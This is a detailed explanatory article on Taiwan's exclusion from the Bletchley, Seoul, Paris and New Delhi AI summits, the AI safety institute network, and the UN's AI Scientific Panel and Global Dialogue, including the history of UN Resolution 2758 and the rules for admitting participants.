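# Taiwan's exclusion from international AI safety summits and UN-centred AI governance

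## Taiwan's diplomatic status and the forums that discuss AI

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy whose official name is the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China, with its capital in Beijing, has never controlled the island but claims sovereignty over it. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, but the government in Taipei has no seat of its own in the main international forums on AI safety and governance: the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the network of government AI safety institutes, and the scientific panel and annual dialogue that the United Nations set up in 2025. Having a seat here means taking part through an official government delegation that the organiser lists as such. Taiwanese experts and one ambassador-at-large have attended several of these events, but not as an official delegation in this sense.

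Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations that train and run such models. A chip producer might matter to AI safety because developers need very large numbers of accelerators to train a frontier model. This puts the chipmakers, and the government that regulates them, in a position to know where the chips go and perhaps to restrict the supply.

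### How Taipei lost the UN seat

The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN in 1945. Its government was then fighting a civil war against the Chinese Communist Party, and in 1949 it retreated to Taiwan. It kept China's seat in the General Assembly and the Security Council for another 22 years, while the People's Republic governed the mainland. Each government claimed to be the only legitimate government of China and refused diplomatic relations with any state that recognised the other. The dispute at the UN was therefore over which government represented all of China, and neither asked for a separate seat for Taiwan.

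The United States did want something like that. In 1971 it proposed that the UN seat Beijing and also keep a place for Taipei, and on 25 October it tried two procedural routes to that end. It backed a motion to treat the removal of the Republic of China as an "important question", which under the UN Charter would have needed a two-thirds majority. The motion failed by 59 votes to 55 with 15 abstentions, figures that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs still gives in its own history of the day. The United States then moved to strike the expulsion clause from the draft resolution that Albania, Algeria and 21 other states had sponsored, and lost again, by 61 to 51 with 16 abstentions. The Republic of China's delegation announced that it would take no further part in the session. The Assembly then adopted the draft as Resolution 2758, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. (That is 76 of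 111 votes cast, just over two-thirds, though some governments may have voted differently once the outcome was plain.)

The Assembly did not adopt two other proposals. A Tunisian draft would have let the government in Taipei stay on under the name "Formosa", and a Saudi one would have affirmed the right of the island's people to self-determination.

*Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971) contains the full text of the resolution, sent to the Security Council the day after the Assembly adopted it. The Assembly restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic and recognised its government's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-Shek", then the president in Taipei, from the UN and from "all the organizations related to it", which extended the decision to the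 UN's agencies.

The resolution does not mention Taiwan by name. It also does not address who has sovereignty over the island or whether its government might take part in UN work other than as China. Beijing nevertheless interprets the resolution as covering Taiwan, while Taipei, Washington and others interpret it as deciding only who holds China's seat.

### Recognition, and two senses of "one China"

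Only 12 states now recognise Taipei, Blanchard reported for Reuters on 6 November 2026 in *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*. Infobae's *Inversión en infraestructura y en tecnología, la respuesta regional* (2026) lists seven in Latin America and the Caribbean: Belize, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Taiwan's foreign minister mentioned four others, Eswatini and the Pacific states of the Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu, when he opened a trade office for the allies in November, according to Fakti.bg's *Тайван откри нов търговски офис за разширяване на икономическото сътрудничество*. The twelfth is the Holy See, which is not a UN member. Taipei therefore has formal relations with 11 of the 193 UN member states.

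Taiwan had 22 diplomatic allies in May 2016. *Taiwan's Position in the World* (2024), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, counts ten that have since switched recognition to Beijing, most recently Nauru in January 2024. The remaining allies can raise Taiwan's case in UN meetings that its own diplomats cannot attend, and they come under pressure for it. In October 2026, China sanctioned ministers from Paraguay and Belize. Blanchard's *US says it opposes Chinese 'coercion', after Belize, Paraguay ministers sanctioned* (2026) called the sanctions largely symbolic because ministers from Taiwan's allies seldom travel to China.

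Every government with an embassy in Beijing has some version of a "one China" position. Beijing's own position, the one-China *principle*, is that there is one China, Taiwan is part of it, and the People's Republic is China's sole legal government. A one-China *policy* is the position of another government, which recognises Beijing without necessarily accepting its claim to Taiwan. These policies vary, but they all limit governments to unofficial relations with Taiwan, because Beijing makes this a condition of diplomatic relations. Unofficial relations can still be extensive. In April 2024 Taiwan had representative offices, which are not embassies, in 62 UN member states.

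The United States is a well-documented example of a government that recognises Beijing but still supports Taiwan's participation in international organisations. It ended diplomatic relations with Taipei on 1 January 1979. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides that nothing in it is a basis for supporting Taiwan's exclusion from international organisations. Since a policy review in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, Washington has supported Taiwan's membership of bodies that do not require their members to be states. In other bodies it encourages "meaningful participation", the phrase Taiwan's supporters use for taking part in a body's work without necessarily being a member.

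This distinction affects how the host of an AI summit can include Taiwan. A government that has fully endorsed Beijing's one-China principle would contradict itself by seating a Taiwanese delegation as that of a separate state. A government with a policy like that of the United States can invite Taiwanese officials under some formula short of recognition, but it then has to consider how Beijing will respond.

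### Ways of taking part in an international body

Full membership is only one way in, and statehood is a formal condition of fewer of the others than one might expect.

| Form of participation | What it gives | Does it require statehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A full part in decisions | Depends on the body: yes in the UN, no in some economic organisations |
| Observer | Attendance, usually with a chance to speak, but no vote | Not in itself, though the body has to agree |
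| Invited guest | Attendance at a particular meeting | No; the host or presiding officer decides |
| Accredited organisation | Attendance by a company, university or civil-society group on its own behalf | No |
| Expert in a personal capacity | A place on a panel or in a working group | No; the expert represents no government |

Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization, the Asian Development Bank and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where it counts as an economy or a separate customs territory. China is also a member of all three. To take part, Taiwan has had to accept other names. At Beijing's insistence, the Asian Development Bank lists it as "Taipei, China", and APEC lists it as "Chinese Taipei". The International Monetary Fund admits only "countries", and Taiwan is not a member.

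Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, as an observer from 2009 to 2016. For most of that period its president was Ma Ying-jeou, who signed trade and tourism agreements with China. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, declined to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland both belong to "one China", and Beijing began blocking Taiwan's attendance in 2017. On 18 May 2026, the Assembly rejected a proposal to invite Taiwan. The news site AsiaOne reported that China's delegate opposed Taiwan's participation "in any form" and that Pakistan sided with China, while Palau argued that excluding Taiwan weakened disease surveillance.

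In 2013, the president of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, invited Taiwan to attend the agency's three-yearly meeting as a guest. Beijing acquiesced, but Taiwan has not been invited since.

Taiwan was not a UN member state in 2009 or 2013, and it is not one today. In the health and aviation cases, Beijing's consent changed, so a rule about statehood cannot by itself explain why Taiwan is absent from meetings that admit observers or guests, though it does explain Taiwan's absence from bodies that admit only states as members.

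Taiwanese organisations and individual experts, such as universities and computer scientists, can share knowledge at a meeting and bring information home, but they cannot commit the government in Taipei to anything or negotiate a text on its behalf.

### The AI forums

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings hosted by the United Kingdom (Bletchley Park, November 2023), South Korea (Seoul, May 2024), France (Paris, February 2025) and India (New Delhi, 2026). Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership, so the host government decides whom to invite, and hosts have included companies and researchers as well as governments. The summits end in non-binding declarations. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a statement about the risks of frontier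 AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final text in Paris.

The safety institute network grew out of those summits. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the Bletchley meeting. At Seoul, a group of governments agreed to link such bodies, and the network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Participation is limited to government institutes or their designated equivalents, so it is narrower than at the summits. Members compare methods and run tests together. In July 2025, for example, they held a joint exercise on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), focusing on leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The network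 cannot give orders to companies. Some members can, such as the European Union's AI Office, but only under their own legislation. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.

The UN General Assembly established both UN bodies through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Their remit excludes military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or Scientific Panel, has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, but the General Assembly appoints the members, so governments make the final decision. The panel mainly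 produces a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The General Assembly asked for this summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out instructions to states.

The panel presents that summary at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The first was in Geneva in July 2026. All UN member states may attend, and companies, academics, technical experts and civil-society groups may take part if they register under that session's arrangements, according to *UN AI Governance*, a guide by Global Partners Digital, which works on digital policy and human rights. The meeting produces a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. Because governments do not negotiate its wording, it carries less political weight than an agreed text would.

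The next round, in New York in 2027, will come closer to negotiation. The UN General Assembly asked that meeting's co-chairs to hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Other participants may contribute views, but the consultations are among governments.

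## Who was invited to the AI summits and the safety institute network

Taiwan's government is not on the participant or signatory lists published by the organisers of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, or among the members of the safety institute network. The record for New Delhi is less complete. Taiwanese individuals attended some of these meetings, but it is often unclear whether they sat in the official sessions or spoke at events nearby.

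The lists and declarations also don't show why Taiwan is missing from them, because they contain no requests or refusals. A host may have turned down a request from Taipei, or Taipei may never have made one.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit has the fullest record. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees last updated the day before the summit opened, includes 27 governments besides the UK, seven multilateral organisations, 46 universities and civil-society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. The governments listed include China, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, but Taiwan does not appear on the list.

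China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days, but the organisers did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. China also joined the Bletchley Declaration. In *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, ITPro counted 28 countries behind the declaration, which match the 27 listed governments plus Britain.

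None of those 28 governments had diplomatic relations with Taipei, so Taiwan had no ally at Bletchley to argue its case, as Palau can from its own seat at the World Health Assembly. Several of the governments present, including the United States, do support Taiwan's participation in international bodies in general terms.

Statehood was no obstacle for companies and universities, which were also on the list. The organisers invited the chip industry, and Nvidia, Arm, Graphcore, IBM and Samsung Electronics attended. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, did not attend, and neither did any other Taiwanese company, university or institute. It is unclear whether TSMC declined an invitation or never received one. Participants from mainland China included Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation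 that works on AI safety.

It is hard to establish whether any Taiwanese individuals attended. The Taipei Times (2023) reported during the summit that about 100 people were expected and that the British government refused to disclose the guest list. The public document lists only organisations, so a Taiwanese researcher employed at Stanford or Oxford could have attended without being named. Such a researcher would have attended on behalf of a foreign university and would not have represented Taipei.

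### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, with a virtual session for leaders on 21 May and a meeting of ministers in Seoul the next day. The summit produced several documents, which list different sets of governments.

The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), lists the fewest participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Neither China nor Taiwan is listed.

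The list for the summit as a whole was wider. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including both hosts and China. It also lists nine universities and civil-society groups and 18 companies and industry bodies, none of them Taiwanese. Samsung, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI all attended again. Chips came up at least in passing, when South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to share examples of low-power AI chips as a way to limit the technology's energy demand.

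Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then backed a third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says China took part in person, with representatives from government, companies, universities and civil society, and joined the discussions on safety. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* also reports that China attended the ministers' session. Neither account gives the rank of the Chinese official.

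Eight governments signed the ministerial statement without being on the list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Because a government could associate itself with the outcome in this way, Taiwan's absence from the participants list would not be conclusive by itself, but Taiwan is not among the signatories either.

### Paris, February 2025

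The third summit was much larger. Corbet and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *World leaders, CEOs and scientists from over 100 countries are meeting*, that about 100 countries were represented and that China sent a more senior official than before, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing.

The main official record lists signatories rather than attendees. DW (2025) reported that the United States and Britain attended but declined to sign, so a government missing from the list might still have had a delegation at the summit.

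China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but Taiwan is not among the signatories. The French presidency's list of countries has 58 entries, including Estonia twice. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatories on the day, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) reported 61 three days later. Some governments may therefore have signed late, but nothing suggests that Taiwan was one of them.

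The Vatican, one of the 12 states that recognise Taipei, signed the Paris text, whereas none of the 12 had been at Bletchley or Seoul. Organisations other than governments also signed, including the French computing institute INRIA, the company Hugging Face, and BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups. A Taiwanese institute could in principle have signed on the same footing, but none did.

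There is better evidence of a Taiwanese presence in Paris than at either earlier summit. An issue of the French Treasury's economic bulletin on Taiwan from that month has the headline "Une délégation taïwanaise présente au Sommet de l'IA de Paris" (a Taiwanese delegation present at the Paris AI summit). This confirms that a delegation came, but the headline does not show whether its members were officials, executives or researchers, or whether France had invited them as representatives of a government. The item appears under bilateral relations, between one on a Taiwanese software company's purchase of a French start-up and one on talks between Foxconn and Renault. That placement fits a business delegation at least as well as an official one.

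The best-documented Taiwanese participant is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024 and afterwards its cyber ambassador-at-large. Two weeks after the AI Action Summit, Tang spoke of having attended it. On another occasion, Tang gave the summit as an example of being "summoned by missions of Taiwan around the world" to share Taiwan's experience, which suggests that Taiwan's diplomats were involved in the visit and that it was not just a private trip. Tang has also said that "we were part of" the summit, and mentioned the launch there of ROOST, a project to build open-source tools for online safety.

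Tang's programme entries with a known room and time are for events elsewhere in the city. *Audrey Tang*, a speaker page from the École normale supérieure (ENS), a Paris university, lists Tang as "Taiwan Cyber Ambassador" for a session on AI, democracy and social justice from 13:30 to 14:30 on 11 February. The leaders' plenary took place that day at the Grand Palais, across the river.

The Boston Global Forum, an American non-profit, held a second session at the same university an hour later. Its *AI Action Summit Event* (2025) gives the agenda. The group chose Tang for an award that year and wrote in its announcement that Tang had expressed gratitude "at the AI Action Summit Paris" (Boston Global Forum, 2025). Organisers evidently used the summit's name for meetings well outside the official venue, so Tang's statements about attending could refer to the Grand Palais, the university sessions,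 or both.

The agenda for the second session also lists a Yi-Jing Lin, without an affiliation. A deputy minister at Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had the same name at the time. If they were the same person, a serving member of Taiwan's government was on the programme of a side event. The agenda alone does not establish that they were, or that the person listed attended.

Tang's status in Paris was therefore only partly official. Tang held a title from the government in Taipei, used it in public and apparently travelled with the help of its missions. But Taiwan did not have a seat at the summit, since no French list includes a Taiwanese government delegation and Taiwan's name is not on the text.

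### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was open to far more people than the Bletchley summit. According to the Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Myanmar Ambassador Attends India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), representatives of over 100 countries came, including more than 20 heads of state, and ministerial delegations from 45 countries. China's delegate at the plenary on 19 February was Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, who ranked below the vice premier China sent to Paris. Chen presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to I-AIIG (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

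Totals of this kind do not show which governments took part. *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), a feature from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, gives a partial list that is of little help. It lists 12 national pavilions at the exhibition beside the summit, including Australia's and Tajikistan's, and one shared by African countries. Taiwan had no pavilion, but neither did China or the United States, which both regularly take part in the summits.

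Most of the evidence about Taiwan comes from Taiwanese who attended. Mumin Chen heads the Taipei Economic and Cultural Centre, Taiwan's representative office in India. In an interview with an Indian news agency on the sidelines of the summit, carried by Asianet Newsable (2026), he said that four experts had come from Taiwan and that some would serve as panellists. He called them "a Taiwanese delegation".

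Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, identified three people at the summit:

- Liu Ching-yi, vice chair of the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence and a professor at National Taiwan University
- Chen Ling-jyh, chief executive of the Taiwan AI Academy
- Hsia Yun, a researcher on international collaboration and cybersecurity governance at the National Institute of Cyber Security

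They are presumably three of the four. The National Institute of Cyber Security answers to Taiwan's digital ministry, so at least one of them worked for a public body, but as a researcher without authority to speak for the government. Hsia hoped that Taiwan could in future "participate more deeply in discussions on AI governance", wording that a member of an accredited government delegation would be unlikely to use.

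This was closer to the summit proper than anything documented for Tang in Paris. Chen said the experts came to attend the summit itself and speak on its panels. But the panels were also open to companies, academics and civil society, so speaking on one was not the same as sitting among the ministers. Neither Chen nor Focus Taiwan claimed that a Taiwanese official had sat in the leaders' plenary. "Delegation" was also Chen's own word, and a representative office has an interest in using it. An Indian document listing Taiwan among the participating governments would be much stronger evidence of official participation.

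### The safety institute network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has a small, fixed membership. Its *Mission statement* (2024), issued at the launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, lists the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor Taiwan was a founding member.

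The network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the ten countries and the EU at the leaders' session had adopted six months before. Germany and Italy had backed the statement but were not among the network's founders, although *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described them at the time as potential members. Kenya became a founder without having backed the statement. The founders seem to have settled the membership among themselves instead of applying a rule.

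The mission statement contains no procedure for joining. Its closest thing to a membership criterion is its description of members as institutes or offices with a government mandate to work on AI safety and evaluation. It does not require the government to be a UN member, and one of the network's members, the European Commission, is not a state. One of the network's four priorities is to "actively engage countries, partners, and stakeholders in all regions", which could cover cooperation with non-members.

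Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, part of its Ministry of Digital Affairs, tests language models. On paper, it resembles the founding members' "government mandated offices" closely enough that it could plausibly apply to join the network. Neither the mission statement nor the network's later announcement mentions an application from Taiwan, but such documents are unlikely to list applicants, so it is unclear whether Taiwan has ever asked to join. The existing members would have to agree to admit it, and all of them have diplomatic relations with Beijing or, in the European Commission's case, represent states that all do.

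The network had the same ten members a year later, when they met in San Diego and renamed it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and mentioned no additions or departures. The new name refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, so it describes the work of Taiwan's centre better than the old one did.

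Tang was in San Francisco for the launch, or for a meeting held around it. Tang has described attending "the convening of International AI Safety Institutes" to explain how Taiwan deals with the harms of AI-generated material such as deepfakes, but did not say in what capacity or who sent the invitation. If the account is accurate, someone thought Taiwan's experience relevant enough to present to the institutes' staff or their guests. Tang's attendance does not make Taiwan an observer of the network, and the mission statement does not provide for observers.

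### The advisers to the International AI Safety Report

The summits also produced an ongoing scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it after Bletchley, and independent researchers write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At Seoul, governments resolved to support further editions to give policymakers a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI.

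Governments choose the members of a separate panel that advises the report's writers. Before the Seoul summit, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* described the panel as including representatives of Britain, South Korea "and other leading AI nations". For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. The 30 countries included China but not Taiwan.

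Those 30 countries are the 28 that were at Bletchley, plus Chile and Mexico, so the guest list that the British government drew up for a two-day meeting in 2023 largely settled which countries have an adviser on the report. Exclusion from the panel has a more lasting effect than absence from a conference, because the panel comments on drafts of a report that officials in many countries will later read as a summary of the science. Taiwanese researchers can still contribute through their published work, but the government in Taipei has had no adviser on the panel.

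### The British answer, and the summit in Geneva

On 25 November 2024, four days after the network's launch, the British peer David Alton asked in a House of Lords written question whether the government intended to support Taiwan's participation in future sessions of the AI Safety Summit. Jenny Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 12 December that Britain supports Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in international forums, as a member where statehood is not a prerequisite and as an observer or guest where it is. She added: "Attendance at future AI Safety Summits is a matter for each event's host country."

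Alton (2024) published the exchange on his website under the title *Taiwan* and called the reply a dodge. The reply correctly describes how the summit series works, because Britain could not have invited Taiwan to Paris or New Delhi itself. But Britain could have urged the French or Indian governments to invite Taiwan, and the reply does not commit Britain to doing so.

The minister's answer also fits poorly with Britain's own record. Britain hosted the 2023 summit and was free to choose the guests, who included universities, companies and the European Commission. Its stated policy would have allowed it to invite Taiwanese officials as guests. It also co-organised the Seoul summit. Alton had asked only about future summits, so the minister did not have to explain the earlier choices, and she did not say whether Taipei had sought an invitation to either summit.

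In a second answer that day, about Taiwan's exclusion from UN bodies, Chapman said Britain always considers opportunities to engage with Taiwan "in the margins of international events". Tang's sessions at the university in Paris two months later were roughly this kind of engagement, although France was the host.

Switzerland will make the next decision on invitations. Its president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Geneva summit is to take place at the Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its summit delegate.

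Switzerland has said what kinds of participants it wants but has not published a list of governments. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss communications office, BAKOM, promised to bring together governments, international organisations, academia, companies and civil society. It also announced the "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These events look like the easiest way for Taiwanese companies and universities to take part, since they can attend under their own names and the host need not decide what to call Taiwan.

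An invitation to officials from Taipei would be harder. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) quoted Katharina Frey, an adviser on AI at the Swiss foreign ministry, as saying that the summit's name "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality". Swiss officials also spoke of inclusiveness, but neither value settles whether Taiwanese officials should be invited. Neutrality could be a reason to admit them under an agreed name, or to leave them off the list and stay out of the dispute. The Swiss government has not said publicly which it intends to do, and no published document shows that Taiwan has asked for an invitation or that Switzerland has refused one.

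## How the UN's AI panel and dialogue admit participants

The host of an AI summit can invite anyone, but the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue have written rules of admission. Most come from a resolution the General Assembly adopted in August 2025. Neither that resolution nor the UN's registration instructions for the Dialogue mention Taiwan. Under these rules, a Taiwanese scientist could have applied to the Panel without any government's help, and a Taiwanese university could have asked to send someone to the Dialogue. But UN officials chose among the candidates and checked every registration, and the rules don't show how those officials would treat someone from Taiwan.

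### Applying to the Scientific Panel

The Secretary-General's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and candidates applied as individuals. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the position was unpaid, and applicants had to fill in an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The UN General Assembly also required them to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

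The call covered much more than computer science, including AI infrastructure, security, economics, international law and standards. It didn't list semiconductors by name, but a specialist in chip supply could reasonably have applied under infrastructure.

Applicants did not need a government nomination, but a government's support could help because, under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Some governments also took part earlier in the process. In Algeria, the University of Jijel's *Call for applications* passed on an invitation from the country's UN ambassador. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* included a "national validation step", which required applicants to submit their files to their home institution ten days before the final submission to the UN. This step was an Algerian arrangement, not a UN requirement.

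Taiwan has no UN ambassador to circulate such a notice, and its government cannot nominate anyone as a member state. One of its diplomatic allies could perhaps have nominated a Taiwanese scientist, since the resolution does not restrict states to nominating their own citizens.

The UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them, AP (2026) reported: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, or about one applicant in 65.

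Selection for the 40-member panel depended on more than qualifications. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees were ineligible, and the list had to balance regions and sexes and include people from developing countries. The panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

### The vote on the 40 names

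The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' official press summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

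The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to AP, she added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and was concerned about how opaque the selection had been. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian who works for the state-owned bank Sberbank.

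There is no evidence that Paraguay, which recognises Taipei, meant its vote as a protest on Taiwan's behalf. The UN's summary records no explanation from Paraguay, which may simply have sided with Washington. Neither the summary nor AP's report mentions the United States or any state that recognises Taipei raising Taiwan's exclusion, but the summary is not a verbatim record and could be missing a brief remark.

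Taipei's allies have later opportunities to speak. The panel's co-chairs answer questions at the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the first such session, on 19 June 2026, the Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel's scientific work. The Holy See, which recognises Taipei, took part as an observer, so a state does not have to be a UN member to speak at these sessions.

### Could a Taiwanese citizen serve?

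Nothing in the resolution or the open call disqualifies a Taiwanese citizen, since neither requires candidates to be citizens of a UN member state. The United Nations describes the call as open to candidates from "all countries and regions", though that wording may not have been chosen with Taiwan in mind. Members serve in a personal capacity, so appointing a Taiwanese scientist would not mean recognising the government in Taipei. Members' own governments do not have to approve of the panel either, and two Americans serve on it even though Washington voted against it.

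The harder problem is how to record a Taiwanese member's nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a country beneath each name, often not the one where the person works. For example, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh appears under Iran, and Alvitta Ottley of Washington University in St. Louis appears under Saint Kitts and Nevis. Haitao Song and Jian Wang appear under "People's Republic of China", and nobody appears under Taiwan. The UN would therefore still have to decide how to list a Taiwanese scientist working at an American university, unless the scientist also held another passport.

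The UN Secretariat usually calls the island "Taiwan, Province of China". If it applied that label to a candidate, it would presumably count the person as Chinese, and the candidate would compete with every applicant from mainland China for the two places allowed per nationality. Counting Taiwanese as a separate nationality would avoid this competition, but Beijing would almost certainly object. The UN has not had to choose in public, because no member of the panel is listed as Taiwanese.

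Any objection from Beijing to a candidate would probably matter most before the list reached the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and members voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov did not keep him off the panel. China could have voted against the list, but that would have meant opposing its own two experts. However, a Secretary-General who wanted an easy vote might leave out a candidate Beijing was likely to oppose, and outsiders would have no way of telling. The UN has explained its criteria and given totals, but it has not published its decisions on individual applicants.

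It is therefore unclear whether anyone from Taiwan applied. The absence of a Taiwanese member is weak evidence of exclusion by itself, because 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the panel either. A documented case of the UN ruling a well-qualified Taiwanese applicant ineligible would be much stronger evidence.

All 40 members' terms run until 11 February 2029, and the resolution has no procedure for replacing someone who leaves early, so the next open call may be years away. There may never be another, because the General Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews its digital policy during the session that begins in September 2027.

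### Who may attend the Global Dialogue, and who may speak

In practice, the organisers defined participants in the Dialogue more narrowly than the resolution, which refers to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" rather than "Member States" and so might seem to leave room for Taipei. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an event notice, lists member states, UN observers, intergovernmental organisations with observer status, UN entities and registered stakeholders, but no other governments.

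Governments take part through their UN missions, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. Taiwan has no mission and is not an observer, so its government could not register its own delegation.

Everyone registered through one website, where the United Nations listed the documents each group had to upload. A member state submitted a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, naming its delegates. A university, company or non-governmental organisation (NGO) submitted a letter on headed paper signed by its head or the relevant department. Every participant also supplied a copy of a passport or national identity document. People not backed by an organisation could not attend, and the organisers reviewed each request before confirming it.

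The document requirements for Geneva were fairly light for an NGO. Many UN meetings admit only NGOs with consultative status, an accreditation that UN member states grant and can block. The list of documents for Geneva does not mention it, so a Taiwanese group without it could at least submit a request.

Registration admitted people to the meeting but did not guarantee them a chance to speak. In *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, López and Tammsaar (2026), the meeting's co-chairs and the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, explained how to request a speaking slot. Member states signed up through e-deleGATE, the UN's online portal for diplomatic missions, while other stakeholders filled in a separate web form.

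The programme also separated governments from other speakers for part of the time. Leaders and ministers spoke in governmental sessions of the plenary, and companies, academics and civil-society groups had a plenary session open to them. The thematic discussions were more mixed, with a member state and a non-governmental stakeholder co-chairing each one. A Taiwanese minister could not have asked to speak in the governmental sessions, although a Taiwanese professor could have asked to speak in the thematic discussions on the same terms as a professor from Japan.

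### Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the conference centre that will also host the 2027 AI summit. The United Nations counted over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government, more than 60 ministers, and representatives of more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations, companies and other stakeholder organisations. The totals do not show whether any of these organisations was Taiwanese.

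There were only 12 official sessions, so most attendees cannot have spoken from the platform. A Taiwanese university that asked for a speaking slot and didn't get one would have been in the same position as hundreds of other organisations. To show that it was turned down because it was Taiwanese, it would need further evidence, such as a written refusal that mentioned its name or its representatives' passports.

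The four themes were AI's opportunities and wider effects, unequal access to the technology, safety, and human rights. Chip supply relates most directly to access. In their summary, the co-chairs listed computing power among the "persistent divides" that affect which countries can develop and benefit from AI.

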